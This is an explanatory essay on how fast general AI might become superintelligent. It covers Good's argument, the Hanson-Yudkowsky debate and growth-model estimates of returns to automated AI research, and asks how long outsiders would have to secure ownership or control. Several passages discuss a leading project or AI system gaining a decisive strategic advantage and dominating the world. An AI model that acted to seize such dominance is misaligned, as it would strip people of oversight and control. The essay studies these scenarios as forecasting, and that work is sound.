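# How Fast General AI Could Become Superintelligence, and How Long Anyone Would Have to Secure a Share of the Future

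## What take-off speed means and what it would mean to secure a share of the future

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human cognitive work as well as skilled people can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Take-off is the period between the two, and take-off speed is how quickly AI gets from one to the other. This speed is separate from the date AGI arrives. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away can still think superintelligence would follow within a week.

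Guesses about how long take-off will last run from hours to decades, and some people doubt that it will happen at all. Most writing on the subject concerns safety and military power, but take-off speed also matters for ownership. If AI comes to do most of the world's work, whoever owns or directs the AI systems will hold a large part of what the world produces. People and institutions with money today may want to secure some of that in advance, and how long they have to do so depends heavily on take-off speed.

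### Good's argument

The case for a short take-off goes back to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the central passage and analyses it in *The Singularity* (2010). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are.
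2. People designed the first such machine. A better designer than people could therefore design a better machine than that one.
3. The improved machine could design a still better one, and so on.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Chalmers restates this with three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that each level leads to the next "soon after, absent defeaters". He takes "soon after" to mean within decades, though "within years" also seems reasonable to him. Defeaters include disasters, a lack of will and deliberate prevention. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, and Chalmers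 grants that a critic might deny this.

Good's steps don't specify how long each round of design takes or how much it gains. One way to fill this gap is to suppose that the designers run on the hardware they improve. Chalmers repeats a 1996 calculation by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles for every two years of work the designers experience. The first doubling after human-level AI takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Infinite speed is physically impossible, and Yudkowsky later abandoned the estimate. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. That forecast failed, but it was about when the process would start, not how long it would take.

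Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more recent version in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He narrows Good's loop to AI research, a job people can do entirely on computers. Once AI can do that job, the chips he expects by about 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. Algorithmic efficiency has been rising by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, which amounts to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. Aschenbrenner thinks the automated researchers could fit that decade of progress into a year or less. They would still have to share a limited stock of computers for their experiments, so he estimates that a millionfold rise in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. The tenfold figure is a judgement, which he supports by observing that some human researchers already get ten times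 as much as others out of the same computing power.

### Where take-off starts and ends

AI systems outdo people at some tasks while trailing them at others, so careful observers can date AGI years apart. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls both AGI and superintelligence "very slippery" terms. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder kind of AI by the word, and that dating AGI earlier in this way makes the take-off after it look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

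Definitions of the end point also vary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the classic definition of take-off in *Superintelligence* (2014), measures it from when a machine matches a representative human adult to when it is vastly more intelligent than present humanity combined. An AI that far outdid every expert in their own field would be superintelligent in the common sense of the word but could still fall short of Bostrom's end point.

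In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson models take-off with computing power as the main input. He measures it from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, and treats the step from AGI to superintelligence separately. His best guess is that this last step would take less than a year, unless humanity chooses to go slower. He also distinguishes capabilities take-off, the speed at which AI improves around the AGI level, from impact take-off, the speed at which its effect on the world grows. The two speeds can differ, since a company could have a superintelligent system in its data centres while the economy outside still looked ordinary.

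### How fast is fast

Bostrom sorted the possibilities into three classes, according to how much time people would have to react.

| Class | Length | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond carrying out plans already in place |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond with existing institutions, without time to build new ones |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try policies and correct them, train experts, negotiate treaties |

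Bostrom thought a slow take-off improbable. In a moderate one, he wrote, individuals and groups would try to position themselves to gain from the change, and small groups might get a chance at disproportionate influence. Few people now defend a take-off that lasts centuries. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, even the more gradual scenarios under discussion take only years.

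The best-known dispute over the faster end of the table took place on a blog in late 2008 and later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The economist Robin Hanson opened it with an investment pitch for an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of success might tempt a venture capitalist, and Hanson asked what would persuade a sensible one that the chance existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted future cash flows, because people who believed in such a plan would not talk that way.

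Yudkowsky expected something close to UberTool, but with an AI in place of the tools. He predicted a "fast, local" jump, meaning that one system would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. An AI that can rewrite its own thinking algorithms feeds its output back into the process that produces it. Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either die out or explode, because a steady climb at a pace humans could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. EURISKO, an early program that modified its own rules, was a loop that died out. It made a few useful changes to itself and then ran out of improvements, which he attributed to how little intelligence it had to begin with. He cited human brains as evidence that more intelligence need not get steadily harder to produce, since they are only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our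 size but do vastly more than a chimpanzee's.

Hanson objected mainly to the word "local". He argued that most innovation consists of many small gains spread over many people, so a community that shares its improvements improves faster than anyone working alone. The nearest thing to UberTool in real life was Douglas Engelbart's team, which pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s with the explicit aim of building tools that build better tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson expected software copies of human brains to come before hand-designed AI, and could not see how the leading project in that race would be much more than a year ahead. He thought the leader might make trillions for its shareholders without being able to take over the world.

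Yudkowsky argued by analogy with evolution and Hanson by analogy with economic history, and neither had measurements of AI systems that improve AI. Aschenbrenner agrees with Yudkowsky about the feedback but expects the shortage of computers for experiments to prevent an overnight explosion. For someone hoping to own a share, whether take-off is local matters at least as much as whether it is fast. If Hanson is right, a shareholder in the leading project becomes very rich in a world that still has rivals and courts, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, the shares are worth something only if whoever or whatever directs the winning system decides to honour them.

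### Measuring take-off from outside

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining take-off speed by economic growth rather than intelligence. He called a take-off slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even a "slow" take-off would bring the fastest growth in history. Christiano expected a slow take-off because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and nearly as useful, so weaker AI would transform the economy before AGI arrived. He conceded that nuclear weapons were a large exception.

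Under this definition, a fast take-off has some precedent in the distant past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports a search of estimated world output for any doubling that was not preceded by another at most four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify. Output figures for those early millennia are rough guesses, and neither case involved a single inventor or company. Economic output is also an imperfect measure of take-off, because growth statistics can miss or lag behind changes in what technology can do.

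Cotra's essay, published in February 2026, measures take-off by progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress each calendar year would then bring, measured at the average pace people have achieved over the last twenty years.

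On the fast view that Cotra describes, AI that automates AI research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI then takes months, weeks or even days to produce technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop requires robots and factories as well as software, because machines have to make the chips and everything else AI runs on. Change is more gradual and shows up in the physical world before AI can do all of science, though it still makes the world unrecognisable within years. A third group expects no take-off and thinks automated science would speed research up modestly, or only keep it from slowing down.

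Cotra suspects that different views of this quantity account for most of today's disagreement about AI risk. A decade ago people disagreed about when AGI would come. Now even many who worry little about catastrophe expect AGI within five or ten years, and Cotra thinks they aren't worried because they expect it to change the physical world very slowly. This is an impression of the debate and isn't based on a survey. Two people could also agree about the speed but disagree about how hard it is to make AI systems do what their makers intend.

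In a note to the essay, Cotra adds that a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly throughout a fast take-off. The graph of physical technology better shows how the take-off would feel to people outside the AI companies. This is worrying for an outsider with money, who would see little warning in factories and shops until the decisive part was over.

### Shares, control and dominance

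"Securing a share of the future" can mean several things. An economic share is a legal claim, such as stock, on future income or resources. Control is a say, such as a vote or a board seat, in what AI systems and the organizations that own them do. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

A share of the future and control over it can be held separately. An investor with non-voting stock has only a share, and a regulator who can forbid the release of a model has only control. Both depend on a legal order that enforces contracts and rules, which an actor with a decisive strategic advantage could set aside. Cotra links such an advantage to take-off speed, arguing that if a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else.

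Individuals, organisations and states might all try to secure a share of the future, but their means differ. A rich person can buy stock or back a young company. A foundation can do the same and outlive its founder, within the limits of its charter, whereas an investment fund has to answer to clients who may want their money back before the claim pays out. A company that makes chips or runs data centres can offer an AI developer hardware or computing capacity instead of cash. States can tax, regulate or nationalise. Bostrom thought that a government which saw a project entering take-off might take it over or shut it down, in which case private owners' control might turn out to be worth little.

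### The timing argument

An outsider's opportunity to secure a share of the future depends on three lengths of time: the length of the take-off (*T*), the first developer's lead over the next (*L*), and the time the outsider needs to turn money into a lasting claim (*A*).

Suppose *L* is one year, *T* is three months, and rivals improve at the same pace as the leader. The leader has superintelligence nine months before anyone else has AGI, and an outsider who backed the second-placed developer may own a stake in something that no longer matters. If the lead is the same but take-off lasts five years, the second developer reaches AGI when the leader is a fifth of the way through take-off. Several projects are then competing at the same time, and the outsider can spread the money among them.

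A lead also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the old pace. The "centuries" in Cotra's example must mean at least two, and for a six-month lead to be worth that much, technology would have to move at 400 times the old pace. A lead of the same length can therefore do no more than hurt rivals commercially in one scenario but allow the leader to conquer them in another.

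An outsider can work out when to begin by comparing *A* with *T*. If *A* is longer than *T*, a purchase or negotiation has to begin before AGI to finish in time. Even a long take-off doesn't guarantee enough time, because developers may stop selling stakes, or governments may step in, well before it ends. *A* also varies enormously depending on what the outsider wants. Listed stock takes minutes to buy. A board seat at a private company has to be negotiated, and the company has to be willing. A law that gives a state a say over AI developers can take a legislature years to pass. An eighteen-month take-off would leave time to buy the stock but quite possibly not to pass the law.

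## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Good's argument leaves open how long each round of improvement takes. Better AI can do more AI research, which speeds up progress, but the easiest improvements have already been made, which slows it down. Economists have studied this slowing effect in ordinary research for decades. Many recent models of take-off start from an equation that the economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity.

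### Jones's equation

As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out, the equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology. In models of take-off it usually stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research the software can do with a given amount of computing power. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which *A* rises, and *L* is research labour. (The timing argument above used the same two letters for other things, the time needed to acquire a claim and a developer's lead.) The Greek letters are constants:

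- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda), at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- β (beta), greater than 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, δ L^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as *A* rises. With β = 0.4, for example, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about a quarter.

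Human research has kept advancing because the number of researchers has grown. For software efficiency to grow at a steady rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency λ/β times. This ratio, *r*, is called the returns to research effort.

Once AI does all the research, labour depends on technology. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. This product, *C* × *A*, is known as effective compute. Putting it in place of *L* gives

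dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If *C* is fixed, everything depends on the sign of λ − β. When λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and when it is smaller the growth rate falls. Since *r* = λ/β, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. A self-sustaining acceleration of this kind, with computing hardware held fixed, is a software intelligence explosion.

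Doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce. If doubling research effort then more than doubles efficiency, each doubling of efficiency provides more than enough effort to produce the next.

### A worked example

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but β also affects how sharply. Because λ − β equals β(*r* − 1), each doubling of *A* takes 2^(−β(r−1)) times as long as the one before. As an illustration, suppose that the first doubling takes 3 months and that β is 0.4.

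If the first doubling takes 3 months and *r* = 1.5, each later doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.871, times as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 3 × (1 − 0.871^10) / (1 − 0.871), or about 17 months. At *r* = 1, every doubling takes 3 months, so ten take 30 months. At *r* = 0.7, each later doubling takes 2^0.12, or 1.087, times as long as the one before, and ten take 3 × (1.087^10 − 1) / (1.087 − 1), or about 45 months.

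| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 months | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 17 months |
| 1.0 | 3.0 months | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 3.0 months | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 45 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. The first three doublings take about 8 months at *r* = 1.5 and 10 months at *r* = 0.7, a difference an outside observer could easily miss.

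The totals are sensitive to β. If researchers never duplicated one another's work, λ would be 1 and β would be 1/*r*. If the first doubling still took 3 months, ten doublings would take 13 months at *r* = 1.5 and more than 13 years at *r* = 0.7. So the length of take-off can't be calculated from *r* alone.

### Eth and Davidson's argument

Eth and Davidson (2025) make the best-known case for a software intelligence explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They suppose that AI can do every task in AI research and that the stock of computers then stops growing, and ask what software improvements alone could achieve.

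Progress would jump at the start. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that can train a leading system can then run a huge number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated hundreds of thousands of copies for the systems of early 2025 and expected many millions within a few years. The first copies might be inefficient. If an AI needed thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But efficiency gains would soon reduce the processing needed. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI efficiency was doubling about every six months, and they guess that it might start doubling every month or two.

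They use a toy model to illustrate the separate question of whether progress would then keep accelerating. One AGI writes one research paper a month, and two papers' worth of ideas double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AGIs. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the doublings instead need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and continuing this pattern forever would take 8 months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time.

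They also give examples in which the first doubling takes one month and no work is duplicated. At *r* = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. By their rough estimate, that is about as fast as leading AI systems were already improving from better software and more hardware combined. So even a fizzle could bring a year of fast progress, starting from AI that can already do AI research.

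Eth and Davidson's estimates of *r* from past data range from below 1 to above 1. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays fixed and people don't act to prevent it. They were reluctant to publish the figure because they worried readers would give it too much weight.

### Three loops with different delays

In practice the stock of computers would keep growing, and AI could help with that too. AI could speed up its own progress through three feedback loops: better software, better chip designs and the production of more chips.

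The software loop is the quickest because new software runs on machines that already exist. Ord suggests that a round of improvement takes seconds for scaffolding (the programs that surround a model and let it use tools) and months for pretraining (the first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data). A better chip design helps only after the chips have been made and installed. Expanding production takes years because it requires building factories and the machines that go into them. New manufacturing technology can take even longer. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes on the order of decades.

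The two hardware loops enter the equation through *C*. If computing power grows at a steady rate, software efficiency keeps growing even when *r* is below 1, and its growth rate settles at *r*/(1 − *r*) times that of computing power, or 2.3 times at *r* = 0.7. If better AI also makes computing power grow faster, progress can accelerate at a lower *r*. For instance, if each doubling of *A* eventually led to half a doubling of *C*, any *r* above two-thirds would be enough, although the acceleration would be delayed until the chips were produced.

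*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between research sectors, along with a loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. So even if software progress can't produce explosive growth by itself, the loops together might, but over years rather than months. This slower path would be better for an outsider with money, because chip factories take a long time to build and are hard to hide.

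### Growth without an asymptote

In the worked example at *r* = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 23 months. A graph of *A* would approach a vertical line, or asymptote, at that point. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite efficiency. Those who use such models expect reality to depart from the equation before the asymptote, perhaps after a very large rise.

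Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to an asymptote, although it always leads to one in the simplified form of Jones's equation, where the speed of progress is a power of *A*. If the speed of progress is instead *A* × log *A*, the growth rate keeps rising forever but *A* is finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. As long as improvement is continuous, such growth is limited to a narrow range between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote.

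But AI improves in rounds, because people or AI systems have to design, build and test each version before it can help with the next. The time one round takes is the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so growth has no vertical asymptote, however large the gains are.

An asymptote requires the generation time to fall towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Generations of 1 year, then ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit. If each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's four-year calculation, even a small fixed gain per generation produces an asymptote. Ord finds the same calculation in a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist.

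Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI took over from people and shortened each generation, then settle into a very fast exponential, and eventually level off as AI approached some limit.

In Ord's paper, *r* instead stands for the exponent 1 + λ − β. With β = 0.4 and λ = 0.6, the returns to research effort are 1.5, but Ord's *r* is 1.2. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise their values aren't interchangeable.

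Growth without an asymptote can still be fast. If software became four times as efficient every three months, it would be a thousand times as efficient after 15 months, slightly sooner than in the worked example at *r* = 1.5. Ord points out that even a constant speed-up, such as the tenfold one Aschenbrenner expects, could be dangerously fast.

### What could slow the loop

The equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that researchers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Past progress may also overstate how fast research would go with fixed hardware, because growing computing power let researchers pick the easy improvements at each new scale.

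Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero, but they see no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain uses about 10^24 operations to learn up to adulthood, whereas the largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10^26. This suggests that training could become about a hundred times more efficient just by matching the brain. That is only six or seven doublings, and estimates of the brain's computing power are rough. However, larger training runs would leave more room for improvement, and there is no reason to think the brain is as efficient as a learner can be.

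The equation also accounts for duplicated work, through λ, but past values of λ may not hold. The standard argument infers an explosion from how fast algorithms have improved relative to the research put into them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions that inference because research can be hard to do in parallel. Human research teams grew over years, whereas an AI workforce could become many times larger within months, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems doing research to coordinate better than people do, since copies can share memories and databases. AI can also think faster, which helps with work that has to be done in sequence.

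A more serious difficulty is that the simple model uses all the computing power to run AI researchers and leaves none for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing power needed for researchers, experiments and training, and a shortage of any one of them could weaken the feedback. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well extra thinking can replace extra computing power in AI research. In the main model the two are good substitutes, so an intelligence explosion could happen without more hardware. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, thinking can hardly replace computing power. The results are opposite because the models make different assumptions about what counts as a useful experiment, and Whitfill and Wu had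 limited data, particularly on research computing and wages.

Eth and Davidson have several replies. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments: OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Abundant AI labour could check experiments for errors before they ran and stop them as soon as the results were clear. These replies are weaker if AI's abilities keep growing and only experiments near the largest scale are informative. Eth and Davidson lowered their own estimate of *r* for this reason, and Aschenbrenner made a similar allowance in his tenfold figure.

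*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that limits on the growth of data, like limits on computing power, may slow software progress. AI systems can generate some of their own training data, and they can learn by trial and error where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. Ord notes that performance may level off in fields without such checks. Software could then improve explosively by some measures while AI remained mediocre at, say, judging which people to trust.

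Long training runs directly lengthen the generation time. The most powerful systems can take months to train, and if every improvement needed a fresh run, training would take up much of the take-off. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could train a system effectively ten times as large in a third of the time. If the first run took 2 months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, all the runs together would take 20 months. At 75%, they would take 8 months. Shortening runs this way uses up gains that would otherwise make the AI better, and it must stop somewhere if, as Ord expects, the generation time has a minimum. Davidson separately estimated that the need for training would make the step from fully automated AI research to superhuman AI between one and three times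 as long. Developers can also improve a system without retraining it from scratch, for instance by changing its scaffolding.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose equation underlies the argument for an explosion, expects the economic effects to arrive more slowly. He points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that we each have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

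*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) expresses the idea with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If tasks making up a share *s* of the economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at σ = 0.5 infinitely productive software would add only about 2% to output. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work that AI could do at a third of the economy. At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth.

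These figures assume that people keep dividing their time among tasks as before. In an AI company, they would move to whatever AI couldn't do. If AI could do unlimited amounts of 95% of equally important research tasks, the same formula at σ = 0.3 gives 3.6 times as much research without that move. If everyone moved to the last 5%, each of those tasks would get twenty times as much attention, and total research would rise 72-fold. With 99% of tasks automated, the maximum increase would be about 720-fold. Weak links are a severe constraint while AI does half or three-quarters of the research, but the constraint loosens quickly as AI takes over the last few tasks.

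Jones and Tonetti's simulations show the same pattern across the whole economy. If AI continues the historical trend of automation in American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In both cases, growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. The simulations rest partly on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over in which year, and the results change considerably if those estimates are too high.

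Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The two views conflict less than the dates suggest. Eth and Davidson measure from the point when AI can do all of AI research, which Jones and Tonetti would expect to take a long time to reach. Weak links within AI research could delay that point without slowing progress afterward. Weak links elsewhere, such as in construction or medicine, could keep economic growth slow while AI improved very quickly.

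### Efficiency and intelligence

Near the threshold, small measurement errors can reverse a forecast. Ord adds that returns measured over a limited period can't show whether an explosion will happen, because returns may change later. Even monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% wouldn't prove that an asymptote was coming, since a curve without one can produce the same figures. Measures of ability can mislead too. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes would become infinite, but this would only mean that it had mastered that kind of task.

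Most of these models describe AI becoming cheaper to run rather than more intelligent. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter. But the models may overstate what large numbers of AIs can do. Tadepalli points out that they imply enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model treats the range of tasks AI can do separately from its efficiency and requires both to improve fast enough.

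Eth and Davidson count an improvement in AI ability as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. Nobody knows how many of these doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, and this uncertainty matters much more when *r* is below the threshold than when it is above. In the worked example, if the distance is twenty doublings rather than ten, take-off lasts only about four months longer at *r* = 1.5, but more than eight years longer at *r* = 0.7.

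## What historical data say about the strength of the feedback

If the efficiency of AI software and the research effort behind it have both grown steadily, researchers can estimate the returns to research effort, *r*, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Suppose efficiency triples every year while effort doubles. Efficiency then doubles about 1.6 times for each doubling of effort, so *r* is about 1.6. But nobody has a good record of either quantity, and many published estimates are so close to 1, the value above which progress accelerates, that a modest error could reverse the forecast.

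### Counting papers and staff

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made this comparison for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured output using earlier estimates of how quickly better software had cut the computing power needed for a given performance, and measured effort by counting the research papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9.

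In a comparison by Tadepalli, the estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each subfield, so they had to assume steady progress. Computer chess has a much better record, because ratings show how strong the programs were each year. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated *r* for chess at 0.83, with a margin of error running from roughly 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs have little in common with language models, but the field with the best data gives one of the lowest values, which is a slight reason to doubt the higher estimates.

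Paper counts also miss ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" used in language models, which owe a lot to computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of effort, which combines staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In their units, a growth rate of 1 means 2.7-fold growth in a year. Computing grew at 1.3, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. About two-thirds of research spending goes on computing, so the combined input grew at about 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an *r* of about 0.96. But OpenAI also learns from academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has. Counting that research would lower the growth of effort and raise *r*.

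### A tenfold speed-up in about 18 months

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what Ho and Whitfill's paper-count estimates would mean if AI did all AI research. The calculation uses the equation from the previous section:

1. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software efficiency therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
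3. Progress becomes ten times faster after log₂(10)/0.39 doublings, or about 8.5, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks, but it would be this fast only at the end of the period. The first 17 months would bring nine doublings, or as much software progress as 40 months at today's pace.

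The calculation assumes that *r* stays the same, that neither computing power nor data runs short, and that software twice as good is worth twice as many researchers. It starts from today's pace, taken from a recent estimate of how fast training is becoming more efficient. That may be too slow, because it leaves out the initial jump that full automation would probably bring.

The value of λ is a more serious problem. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They say the data can't determine λ and β separately, and hope the ratio between them is more reliable. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 37 months if λ is 0.6. So the date could move by more than a year and a half without any change in *r*.

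Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the estimates of *r* might be wrong. The estimates would be too high if past gains depended on growing computing power. But most of them also ignore improvements that developers make after pretraining, which would make them too low. Economists have tested equations of this type on inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether the equations still hold when the research workforce grows a hundredfold.

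### Can researchers make up for missing computers?

Ho and Whitfill suggest a simple way to correct *r* for a fixed stock of computers. They suppose that labour accounts for a third of research input and computing for two-thirds, in line with their shares of spending. Doubling labour alone then produces only a third of a doubling in research input, which divides every estimate of *r* by three. The language-model estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the others are also below 1.

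The correction assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is exactly 1. If the elasticity is higher, extra researchers can make up for missing computers and the correction is too large. If it is lower, progress eventually reaches a limit, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu got their two opposite answers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

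Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute computing for researchers should respond by buying far more computing per researcher, and the companies did. These price and spending changes give an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, an explosion is possible whenever *r* is above 1.

Their second model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that researchers learn mainly from experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of computing became cheaper. Yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't save money by hiring more researchers instead, since they should have done so if they could.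 The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

Better algorithms don't remove the ceiling in the second model. The number of experiments depends on the ratio of research computing to training computing, and a more efficient algorithm makes both go further by the same factor. If researchers can learn from runs a thousandth of the full size, they can do a thousand times as many, but then the number stops growing again. For it to keep growing, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs. Otherwise, progress would accelerate only if improving the software made further improvements easier to find, and then a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion too. Whitfill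 and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Neither result is very solid. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means the number of large experiments never changes, although the model is supposed to measure what those experiments contribute. The first model has better data, but a different way of calculating the price of computing lowers its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results.

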